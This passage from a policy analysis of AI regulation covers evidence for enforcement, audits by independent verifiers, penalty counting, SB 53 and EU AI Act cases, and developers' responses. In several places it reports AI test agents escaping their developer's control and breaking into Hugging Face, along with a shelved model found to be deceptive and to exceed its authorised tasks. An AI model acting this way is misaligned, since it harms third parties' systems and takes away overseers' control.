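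A cloud company's bills can roughly confirm a training run, but a developer that owns its chips doesn't have them. Electricity use is a partial substitute. The 32 million chip-hours needed for the earlier 400-billion-parameter model would take about 12.8 million kilowatt-hours at 400 watts per chip, not counting cooling. A utility would have a record of that electricity use, but the record wouldn't show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

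Test results require the most expertise to evaluate. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed to break into a test network in all ten attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten will still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. An official would have to know to ask for more attempts, and to ask whether the testers gave the model good tools.

A release is public, so regulators can learn of it without an informant, and outsiders can check some of the safeguards by using the product. Evidence about products and uses is more scattered, but assessing much of it takes only ordinary skills. An employment inspector, for example, can compare shortlisting rates without understanding neural networks. However, inspectors could visit only a few of the 20,000 employers in the earlier example, and would otherwise depend on complaints from applicants, who may not know that a tool rejected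 them.

### Registration, questions and tests

Registration is the simplest way for regulators to find out whom to ask for information. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer would have to file an annual statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement would list the developer's offices, contact people and owners, and the Commerce Department would publish a list of the developers that had filed.

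The ownership rules would require a privately held developer to name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a publicly traded one to name only those with at least 50%. If a cloud company owned 30% of a lab, its stake would appear in the statement while the lab was private but might be left out once the lab listed its shares. Stock market filings would normally reveal the stake anyway, so the omission would matter less.

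Governments can demand documents to learn what happens inside a company, which registration doesn't reveal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September 2026, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

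If those figures are comparable, the public record contained about a third of the incidents the company knew about. But a company can resist a subpoena. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI supplied little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the office.

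The European Commission has broader powers written specifically for AI. Under the AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and answer questions. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint outside experts to help. A developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks a fine for that alone. This seems sensible, since it is much easier to prove that a company withheld a document than that its tests were inadequate.

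Regulators need staff to use powers of this kind. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 people just before its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If 40 models were above the compute threshold, the unit would have fewer than one person per model, and each model may change several times a year.

The EU's AI Office has also opened channels for outsiders to give it information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models. The software firm in the hiring example could use the reporting channel when its supplier withholds information, since it knows better than any official when that happens.

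### Insiders and their protection

Company-wide rules depend more on insiders than rules for models, releases or products do, because people outside a company may be unable to see that it has broken an internal promise. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees who manage the relevant risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes such limits to late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

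A federal draft of June 2026 offered whistleblowers broader protection. It covered employees and independent contractors who provided information about a violation of any federal law or regulation on developing, deploying or operating AI (DLA Piper, 2026). Covering contractors matters because developers hire outside testers, who may be the first to see a safeguard fail.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. The official summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists no whistleblower section. The act would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. The department would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review one from the public, so an engineer might risk her job to send a report that the department never reviews.

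### Two kinds of audit

An audit gives someone outside the company a regular look inside it. Illinois's frontier law already requires independent audits. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls this requirement the main difference between the Illinois law and those in California and New York. The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of audit.

Every large frontier developer would hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had substantially complied with its own safety framework. Very large developers would also need a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that judges whether the framework and the company's practices are *adequate*. The developer in the earlier example promised only to "respond appropriately" to a runaway test. A compliance auditor might pass it even after a two-day delay, but an IVO could report that the promise was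 too weak.

The compliance auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, though the developer could stop it from copying documents or taking notes. For IVOs, the bill allows only security measures that are reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting secrets, and the IVO's report must describe any serious limits on its access. The Attorney General could see an IVO's full report on request but only a redacted version of the compliance audit. This is odd because the Attorney General would bring the case if the audit revealed a breach.

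An IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. If it submitted a report on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to describe how it was responding to any recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to say whether that response was adequate, and the developer would have to send the government a further report by 31 March. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have to report again within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check whether another IVO could reproduce the first one's findings.

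The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations. It requires a description of what the developer has done or "intends to" do about them, although regulations could go further. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. For less urgent problems, pressure on the developer to act would come mainly from the report's publication and the possibility of new regulations.

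King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports this approach because it avoids fixing detailed technical standards in law and can adapt as models change. But the IVO's standard is very hard to apply. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an assessor values a model's benefits at $20 billion a year and worries about an accident that would cause $5 trillion in damage. If the yearly probability of the accident is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $5 billion and the model passes, but if it is 1 in 100, the loss rises to $50 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

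### Paying the verifier

The developer would choose and pay its IVO. To protect the IVO's judgement, the bill would make independence from the AI industry a condition of the licence and set rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding. The separate compliance auditor would not be allowed to have a financial stake in the developer or charge a fee that depends on the audit's result.

These rules don't remove the wish to keep a client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts. An AI verifier would have far fewer possible clients than an accounting firm. If three IVOs shared six very large developers equally, each would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left.

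Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, sees it as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Competition might produce better tests, because an IVO with a good method could sell it to several developers. But developers are the customers, and some will prefer the least demanding verifier. To deter this, the bill provides for revoking an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives IVOs a strong reason to record their concerns, but it may also lead them to write long reports in which the serious concerns are hard to find.

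A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. A claimant would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. There is a practical case for some protection, since few private bodies could insure against a disaster costing more than $1 billion. But removing nearly all liability leaves the threat of losing its licence as the main check on an IVO, and an official who had licensed only two IVOs might hesitate to revoke either licence.

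The market for verifiers is too immature to assume that enough good ones will appear. Many people with the necessary experience have worked for a frontier developer or own shares in one. A strict independence rule would exclude some of them, while a loose one would let them assess former colleagues.

The bill's timetable reflects this uncertainty. Very large developers would have at least a year to hire an IVO after the government licensed the first one able to take on work. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the licensing rules would be due that September. If the first such licence followed six months later, developers would have until at least March 2029. If no suitable body obtained a licence, the duty to hire one would never begin. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity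 and their independence.

The conflict of interest would be smaller if developers paid into a common fund and the regulator assigned each of them an IVO for a fixed term. A developer would then have little to gain from finding a more lenient verifier. The regulator would need to know enough to match verifiers with companies, but licensing verifiers requires similar knowledge.

### Examiners inside the company

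Federal Reserve examiners work with each of the largest American banks throughout the year, rather than relying only on periodic audits. They read internal reports, question managers and tell the bank privately what to fix. They can object to a risky practice before it has broken any rule or cost anyone money.

Examiners at an AI developer could notice that it had stopped reviewing test logs months before an incident. They would also learn how the company normally works and so could more easily recognise an unusual decision. This approach suits company-based regulation of a few large firms. Placing eight examiners at each of ten developers would take 80 people, more than twice the staff of the EU's evaluation unit. A government would need far more to examine every business that uses AI in hiring.

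Constant access doesn't guarantee that regulators will act. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners may come to share the outlook of the people they see every day, or hope to work for them later. Because bank supervision is mostly confidential, outsiders can't easily tell whether examiners are being too lenient. An AI regulator would therefore need some public reporting even if it had staff in every laboratory.

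### Maximum penalties

| Law | Maximum civil penalty | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation, depending on severity | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
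| FRONTIER Act (bill), transparency and verification duties | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately | US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), registration | $10,000 a day | US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day | Federal government |

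SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. The hypothetical lab that spends $5 billion a year but has no revenue must therefore report a critical safety incident in California, but the statute provides no civil penalty if it doesn't. Stan also reports that the EU caps fines at 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a lab with no revenue can still be fined there.

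When a law sets a maximum penalty "per violation", the most a company can be fined depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose a large developer with annual revenue of $6 billion promises in its safety framework that a person will watch every cybersecurity test. It then tests four frontier models every day for 30 days with nobody watching.

| Way of counting | Violations | Maximum under SB 53 | Maximum under RAISE |
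|---|---|---|---|
| One failure by the company | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| One for each model | 4 | $4 million | $10 million |
| One for each day | 30 | $30 million | $88 million |
| One for each model on each day | 120 | $120 million | $358 million |

The New York figures apply the higher amount to every violation after the first, even within a single case. A court might instead apply it only to a company that the state had already penalised.

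The developer earns $1 million about every 88 minutes, so a penalty under the first method would hardly affect it. The FRONTIER Act partly settles how to count violations by treating each day as a separate one, which makes the maximum here at least $30 million, or $120 million if each model also counts separately. The ceiling under the EU AI Act would be $180 million regardless of the count, provided the conduct breached that Act. Basing the ceiling on turnover avoids disputes over counting but gives the Commission very wide discretion over the amount.

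The choice of regulated unit affects how violations are counted. If a duty applies to models, it is natural to count one violation per model, whereas a breach of a company-wide duty is more naturally counted as a single continuing violation. Legislators who want serious penalties for breaches of company-wide duties should therefore state that each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation.

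### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking California's law twice. In February 2026 it alleged that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its safety framework required. Fortune (2026) reports a dispute about whether the model was autonomous enough to need those safeguards. OpenAI considered the criteria ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and thought they were clear.

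The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing state law. The Midas Project made a second accusation in September. It alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). California has announced no penalty over either allegation.

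The second allegation should be easier to settle, because anyone can check whether a document is on a website. The first depends on interpreting a text that the accused company wrote. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A similar rule for safety frameworks would discourage vague wording, but SB 53 doesn't contain one. The first court decision could influence other states with nearly identical laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) likewise expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to matter well beyond the state.

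### Cases under general law

California's largest case against an AI developer so far relies on laws older than SB 53. Bonta sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November, alleging that they had misled and endangered the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The cover page of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. Pho (2026) had reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

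The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and make the defendants give up any resulting profits, plus $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as violations by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted violations of consumer protection law by the number of people who received a misleading statement. A million recipients would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant. The court orders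 may matter more than the penalties, because a judge could require specific changes to how OpenAI tests its models.

Other states have acted on a similar basis. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states jointly demanded information about the July attack. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General, for example, is suing under the state's consumer protection statute and common law, and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

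The Federal Trade Commission has a general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which it has used against many kinds of companies. It can investigate companies by issuing subpoenas, which are demands for evidence and do not mean that the agency has found a violation.

General law has no compute threshold or revenue test, so it can apply to the hypothetical distillation firm as easily as to the largest developer. It is less useful for preventing harm. A deception case requires a misleading statement, so it is harder to bring against a company that promised nothing. In a nuisance case, a judge must decide what safe testing requires without a detailed standard. The FRONTIER Act would limit state rules on frontier safety but preserve generally applicable state laws, so suits like California's could probably continue alongside a federal regime.

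### The EU's first requests

The AI Office acted under a law written for AI. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, it sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. It also asked those with systemic-risk models about their safety duties, as Mätzler reports.

Some of the office's questions concerned the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting on questions to both companies in late November. The Commission had not announced a fine by early December.

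Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models. The Commission could reply that this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although OpenAI never intended its test to reach the real world. The Commission could also argue that the incidents cast doubt on how the companies manage risk for models they already sell in Europe. A duty that applied to the whole company, rather than only to models on the market, would avoid this dispute.

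### Foreign developers and published weights

Companies outside a regulator's territory are harder to inspect and penalise. The FRONTIER Act covers developers operating in interstate or foreign commerce, which appears to include a Shanghai developer that offers its model to Americans. But an American auditor would need access to staff and records in China, where companies must get approval before giving locally stored data to foreign law enforcement. A US court could order the developer to pay $1 million a day, but collecting the money would be hard if the developer had no American assets.

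A regulator has more leverage over developers that want access to its market. The EU requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, so the AI Office has someone to question. In September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A developer that earns $500 million a year from European customers has much more to lose by ignoring the office's questions than one that gives its model away and sells nothing in Europe.

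A foreign developer might declare that nobody may use its model in the EU. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a software firm nevertheless builds the model into a system and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that firm as the model's provider. The regulator can then enforce the rules against a company, but one that knows little about how the original developer trained the model. For a model with systemic risk, the firm might be unable to comply and would have to choose another supplier.

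Open weights make testing easier for regulators, who can download the model and test it as often as they like, without the developer's permission or an API that the developer could monitor. They still won't know what data the developer used to train the model or which earlier tests it failed. And if they discover something dangerous, they can't recall the copies already downloaded.

Regulators can still apply product rules to the businesses that use those copies. An employment regulator can stop the supermarket chain from ranking applicants with a biased foreign model, and a medical regulator can keep a diagnostic tool built on one out of hospitals. Neither regulator has to identify who trained the model. These rules work because supermarkets and hospitals can be found and have licences and reputations to protect. They do much less to stop someone who wants to use the model for a cyberattack.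 A government could require cloud companies to check who rents enough chips to run a very large model, but the invented 30-billion-parameter model would take up only about 15 gigabytes with each weight stored in four bits. It would run on a single high-end gaming graphics card, so its user wouldn't need to rent chips from a cloud company.

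## How companies respond to each kind of rule

Most AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured how developers respond to them. Economists have measured how firms respond to size thresholds in other fields, such as French manufacturing and American banking, where thousands of firms have faced them for years. These studies suggest what to look for in AI, although a handful of developers may respond differently.

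### Staying just below the line

A French firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, report its employment contracts to the government every month, and meet several other requirements that don't apply to a firm with 49. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records from 1995 to 2007 to study how firms responded. Their main sample was about 200,000 manufacturers.

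The number of firms normally falls smoothly as firm size increases, but France has unusually many firms with 46 to 49 employees and far fewer with 50. It also has fewer large firms than the pattern among small ones would predict, which suggests that the rules impose a cost that grows with each worker rather than a one-off expense. Garicano and colleagues estimate that this cost is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour for firms with 50 or more employees. In their model, workers lose most because demand for labour falls, while small firms gain because they can hire at lower wages without taking on the extra duties.

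The drop at 50 employees is less clear when the researchers use a separate set of payroll declarations. That may be entirely because the two sources count people differently, but some of the clustering may come from firms that adjusted the number they reported instead of the number they employed. If a regulator relies on developers' own compute totals, developers could likewise adjust the totals they report instead of the compute they use.

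American banks responded similarly to the Dodd–Frank Act, the 2010 law that followed the financial crisis. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets had to run annual stress tests and create risk committees, and those above $50 billion had further duties. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, found more banks than expected just below both thresholds. They found no such excess before 2010, or at $20 billion and $40 billion, where the law added no duties.

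The number of banks that hold back from growing past a size threshold gives a rough estimate of how much banks think the rules cost. Alvero and colleagues put the cost at 0.41% of annual profits for crossing $10 billion in assets and another 0.11% for crossing $50 billion. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, that is about $4.2 million a year, or the pay of 52 compliance officers. After Congress relaxed the rules in 2018, the estimated cost at $10 billion fell by about half and the cost at $50 billion almost disappeared. That pattern would be hard to explain by anything except the rules.

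Very few banks stayed below the $10 billion threshold for good. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) looked at 93 banks that had reached $8 billion in assets before 2015, and only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Banks approaching the threshold took in deposits more slowly and earned lower returns, then crossed it quickly by buying another bank. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) also found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly. The acquisitions make sense because a bank that has to pay for compliance can spread the cost over a larger business. But the banks being acquired tended to be larger and riskier than usual, even though the law was meant to make banking safer.

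### GE Capital shrinks and MetLife sues

The Dodd–Frank Act also lets a council of regulators place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's collapse could threaten the whole economy. This is company-based regulation without a fixed trigger. The council designated four companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife.

GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, received its designation in July 2013. According to the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016), the company then sold or spun off about $272 billion of assets and cut its total assets by more than half. It also reduced its commercial paper, a form of short-term borrowing that can dry up in a panic, from $43 billion to $5 billion. In March 2016 the company asked the council to lift the designation, and the council did so that June.

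Supervision probably had some influence on GE Capital's decision to shrink, but we can't tell from the public record how much of the $272 billion it accounts for. The company gave four reasons for leaving its old businesses, including changes in the market for lenders of its kind, good prices for the assets it wanted to sell, and a closer fit with General Electric's industrial work. None of the four was the designation. But the company had been meeting the regulators' staff since early 2015 to discuss how its plans might reduce the risk.

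GE Capital could leave the regime only by becoming less dangerous. The council's test concerned the damage that a collapse would cause, so the company had to change its borrowing and its links to other institutions as well as its size. A French firm, by contrast, can avoid rules that start at 50 employees by stopping at 49, which makes it no safer for its workers. An AI law could copy the council's approach by letting a developer leave the highest tier once it showed that its activities no longer carried the relevant risks. This would be difficult because regulators can measure commercial paper but don't yet know how to measure the risk of losing control of a model.

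The insurer MetLife went to court instead, the only one of the four to do so, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2016). In March 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation, holding that the council had departed from its own published guidance without admitting it (Collyer, 2016, *MetLife, Inc. v. Fin. Stability Oversight Council*). The guidance had said the council would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but the council had not done so for MetLife. It had also refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government's appeal ended in January 2018 without a ruling on the merits, and by that October the council had released the last of the four from designation.

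While its lawsuit was pending, MetLife also announced in January 2016 that it would separate much of its American retail business, citing the risk of higher capital requirements as one reason.

A regulator that uses its judgement to choose which companies to regulate has to defend each choice. The European Commission could have to do the same if it designates a model below its compute threshold. A fixed test, such as $500 million in revenue, leaves much less to dispute, but it doesn't cover a dangerous company that falls below it.

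### What carries over to AI

Researchers won't be able to repeat the French study on frontier developers, because there are only five to ten such companies. If one stops just below a threshold, that is a single case, with no smooth distribution to compare it with. GE Capital is the closer parallel, though even in that case the motive is uncertain.

AI developers also grow too fast to stay just below a revenue threshold for long. Suppose a frontier developer earns $480 million a year and expects to double that, and the duties that begin at $500 million would cost it $5 million. Staying under the threshold would mean giving up about $460 million in revenue. A slower-growing company might turn customers away instead. If it earns $495 million and could add $10 million of sales at a 20% profit, the extra $2 million wouldn't cover the new duties.

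The same reasoning applies to compute. Leading developers increase their training compute so quickly that they would pass through the range just below 10^26 operations in months. Clustering is more likely among developers somewhat behind the leaders, who gain little from an extra 20% of training compute, and among firms that modify other companies' models and want to stay below the EU's one-third limit.

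The finding about acquisitions may transfer best to AI. A small lab about to cross a threshold could sell itself to a company that already has a compliance department. Its model would then come under supervision, but there would be one fewer independent developer. Labs also sell themselves for many other reasons, so it would again be hard to prove that the rule caused the sale.

### Who signed the EU's code

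The EU's Code of Practice offers better evidence about AI companies, because each had to decide publicly whether to sign. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) later listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It also lists xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter.

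The number of signatories is weak evidence of how willing companies are to accept safety duties. The safety chapter applies only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk, so most of the smaller signatories took on no additional duties by agreeing to it.

Law is the best explanation for most of the signatures on the EU code of practice, since signing gives a developer an officially accepted way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A developer with $6 billion in revenue faces a maximum fine of $180 million, so if signing made that fine five percentage points less likely each year, it would save the developer an expected $9 million a year. The US government pressed against signing, accusing the European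 Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). It is hard to tell from this statement whether the objection was legal or commercial, because Meta was then the largest American developer of open-weight models, which are harder to monitor after release, and was already fighting the Commission over other laws. Meta still had to follow the Act, so by refusing it gave up legal certainty but kept the freedom to choose how to comply.

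xAI's choice is more informative because it accepted one part and rejected the others. It considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, as Outlook Business (2025) relates. The company must still meet those legal duties, but Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's* (2025) points out that developers who decline to sign do without the legal certainty. For xAI, then, describing how it managed catastrophic risk was apparently less of a burden than the code's terms on training data. Copyright holders can sue over training data, whereas no private party is likely to sue over a weak section on loss of control.

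No major Chinese developer is on the Commission's list. The simplest explanation is that companies with few European customers have little to gain from signing, particularly if they give their models away.

Signing the code also doesn't show that a company changed its practices. At the end of July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI explained how its practices matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Given the timing, the law probably prompted the explanation, but the practices may have been years old.

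More than 180 organisations have signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Far more companies make chatbots or edited images than train general-purpose models, so this figure isn't evidence that companies prefer rules about products.

### Products held back from Europe

Companies sometimes respond to a law by not selling where it applies. The best-known European cases involve Meta and Apple, and neither company was avoiding the AI Act's rules for models.

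In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which work with images as well as text, in the EU, blaming the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. In its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that September, Meta withheld the multimodal versions from people and companies based in the EU, though Europeans could still use products that contained them.

Data protection law explains Meta's decision to withhold the two models from Europe much better than the AI Act's compute threshold does. At the time, Meta was in a dispute with European regulators over data protection law and whether it could train on users' posts and photographs. Meta did release its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, in Europe, although it had trained that model with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold. The larger of the two withheld models was built on a 70-billion-parameter text model,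 which would have taken roughly 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train on about 15 trillion tokens, below the threshold. However, withholding a popular product also put pressure on the regulators.

Apple said in June 2024 that it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act. The law requires companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers", mainly based on turnover and user numbers, to open parts of their products to competitors. It is probably the closest European equivalent to company-based regulation of technology firms. The features reached iPhones in the EU in April 2025. Apple was also adding languages gradually, starting with American English, so part of the delay might have happened without the law.

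A company-based law can cause users to lose access to a product even when the product breaks no rule. A model-based law could have the same effect, but it would more likely lead a developer to withhold one model and sell another, as Meta did under data protection law.

### Secrecy about training compute

Developers disclose less about training compute than they used to, but the timing doesn't support blaming compute thresholds. OpenAI published the figure for GPT-3 in 2020, about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. In March 2023 it omitted the figure from its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. President Biden's executive order, which set the first American compute threshold, came seven months later.

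Since then, disclosure has depended more on how a company releases its models than on where the law applies. Meta published the total training compute for its open-weight Llama 3.1 in the summer of 2024, just as the AI Act was becoming law. That December, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the chip-hours it used to train V3, also an open-weight model. Developers of closed models have mostly not published such figures. Competition best explains this, because a compute total helps rivals work out how efficient a company's methods are.

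Thresholds may now give developers an additional reason to keep their training compute secret, since outsiders can't easily accuse a company of failing to notify the Commission if they don't know how much it used. Public evidence can't distinguish this motive from the older one. The EU code's documentation form still includes training compute, and the AI Office can request the figure without publishing it.

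### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

California's SB 53 required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks from January 2026, but most of the leading companies already had one. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would do the same, and Google, Meta and xAI later published theirs. These earlier frameworks can't be counted as an effect of the law, but it did add a penalty for ignoring them.

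Developers had also begun loosening their commitments before any state could enforce them. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety information until weeks later. Competition explains both cases better than law does, because no American law at the time required either company to act differently.

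Anthropic responded to SB 53 by separating what the law required from what the company had promised voluntarily. In December 2025 it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The first version of that policy, from 2023, had committed Anthropic to pause if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models' capabilities. In February 2026 the company removed its commitment to a unilateral pause.

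There are several possible reasons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company would help nobody by stopping training while competitors went ahead. SB 53 may also have contributed, since it had taken effect only weeks earlier and gives developers a reason to remove promises that a state might enforce. That motive is weaker, though, because Anthropic had already put its legal commitments in a different document. The company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon that month, but the dispute was about military uses of Claude, not when to stop training.

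Competition is the best-supported explanation, mainly because the company gave it and OpenAI had reasoned similarly the year before. But the company was explaining a decision that suited it. Critics can fairly reply that a pledge to stop even when others don't was valuable because keeping it would require a sacrifice.

Splitting the policy into two documents may matter more for regulators than the lost pledge. A cautious company can now put the minimum in the legal document and its more ambitious commitments in the voluntary one. The public could then read an impressive voluntary policy without realising that SB 53's penalties might not apply to it. A state could prevent this by treating any published safety commitment as part of the legal framework, but then developers would publish fewer commitments.

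Honest disclosure poses a similar problem, which ARI's blueprint partly addresses. It would never penalise a developer that files reports on the automation of its research for a truthful disclosure alone, and it would protect a developer that corrected its own errors in good faith. These protections would make it less risky to be candid, but they wouldn't help with promises about future conduct, because the purpose of a rule on such promises is to penalise developers for breaking them.

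### Models that developers chose not to release

Developers held back models long before governments could order them to. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation. It released smaller versions in stages and the full model that November. No law required this, so the company probably acted on its own judgement, though the decision also brought it a lot of publicity.

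Anthropic's limited preview of Claude Mythos in April 2026 also came before the executive order on frontier models. Anthropic may have limited access because it was concerned about the model's hacking ability. It may also have had too few chips to serve everyone, but outsiders can't tell how much that mattered.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is even harder to explain. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

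The fines in SB 53 alone can't explain this. If the model would have earned $200 million a month, a six-week delay would cost about $300 million, far more than the maximum penalty for one violation. Competition would normally have been a reason to release the model.

Liability and government pressure are more plausible explanations. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and by September the company was answering questions from regulators in Europe and the United States. If OpenAI had released a model it knew tended to exceed its instructions, a future plaintiff would have had strong evidence against it. Federal officials had also shown that summer that they could delay a launch, and OpenAI may have expected them to find the same problem.

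All of this is also consistent with the company's own account. A developer whose agents have just broken into another company's computers has good reason to take a failed alignment test seriously, even without the threat of a lawsuit. To separate the explanations, we would need to know whether, before July, OpenAI would have released a model with the same results. It may have records that show this, but it hasn't published any.

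The July attack explains the timing of OpenAI's new review procedures better than SB 53 does. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release, and says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases. SB 53 already covered the right stage of development, because it required large developers to describe how they review a model before extensive internal use. But it had been in force for months before the attack, and it left the content of the review to the company. The investigations that followed the attack may also have affected how strict the new reviews are.

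These cases suggest that a company-based duty can specify where a developer must look for problems without determining what it does when it finds one. A release rule has more influence on that decision. Neither kind of rule explains why a developer would shelve a model before anyone had told it to.

### What the companies ask for

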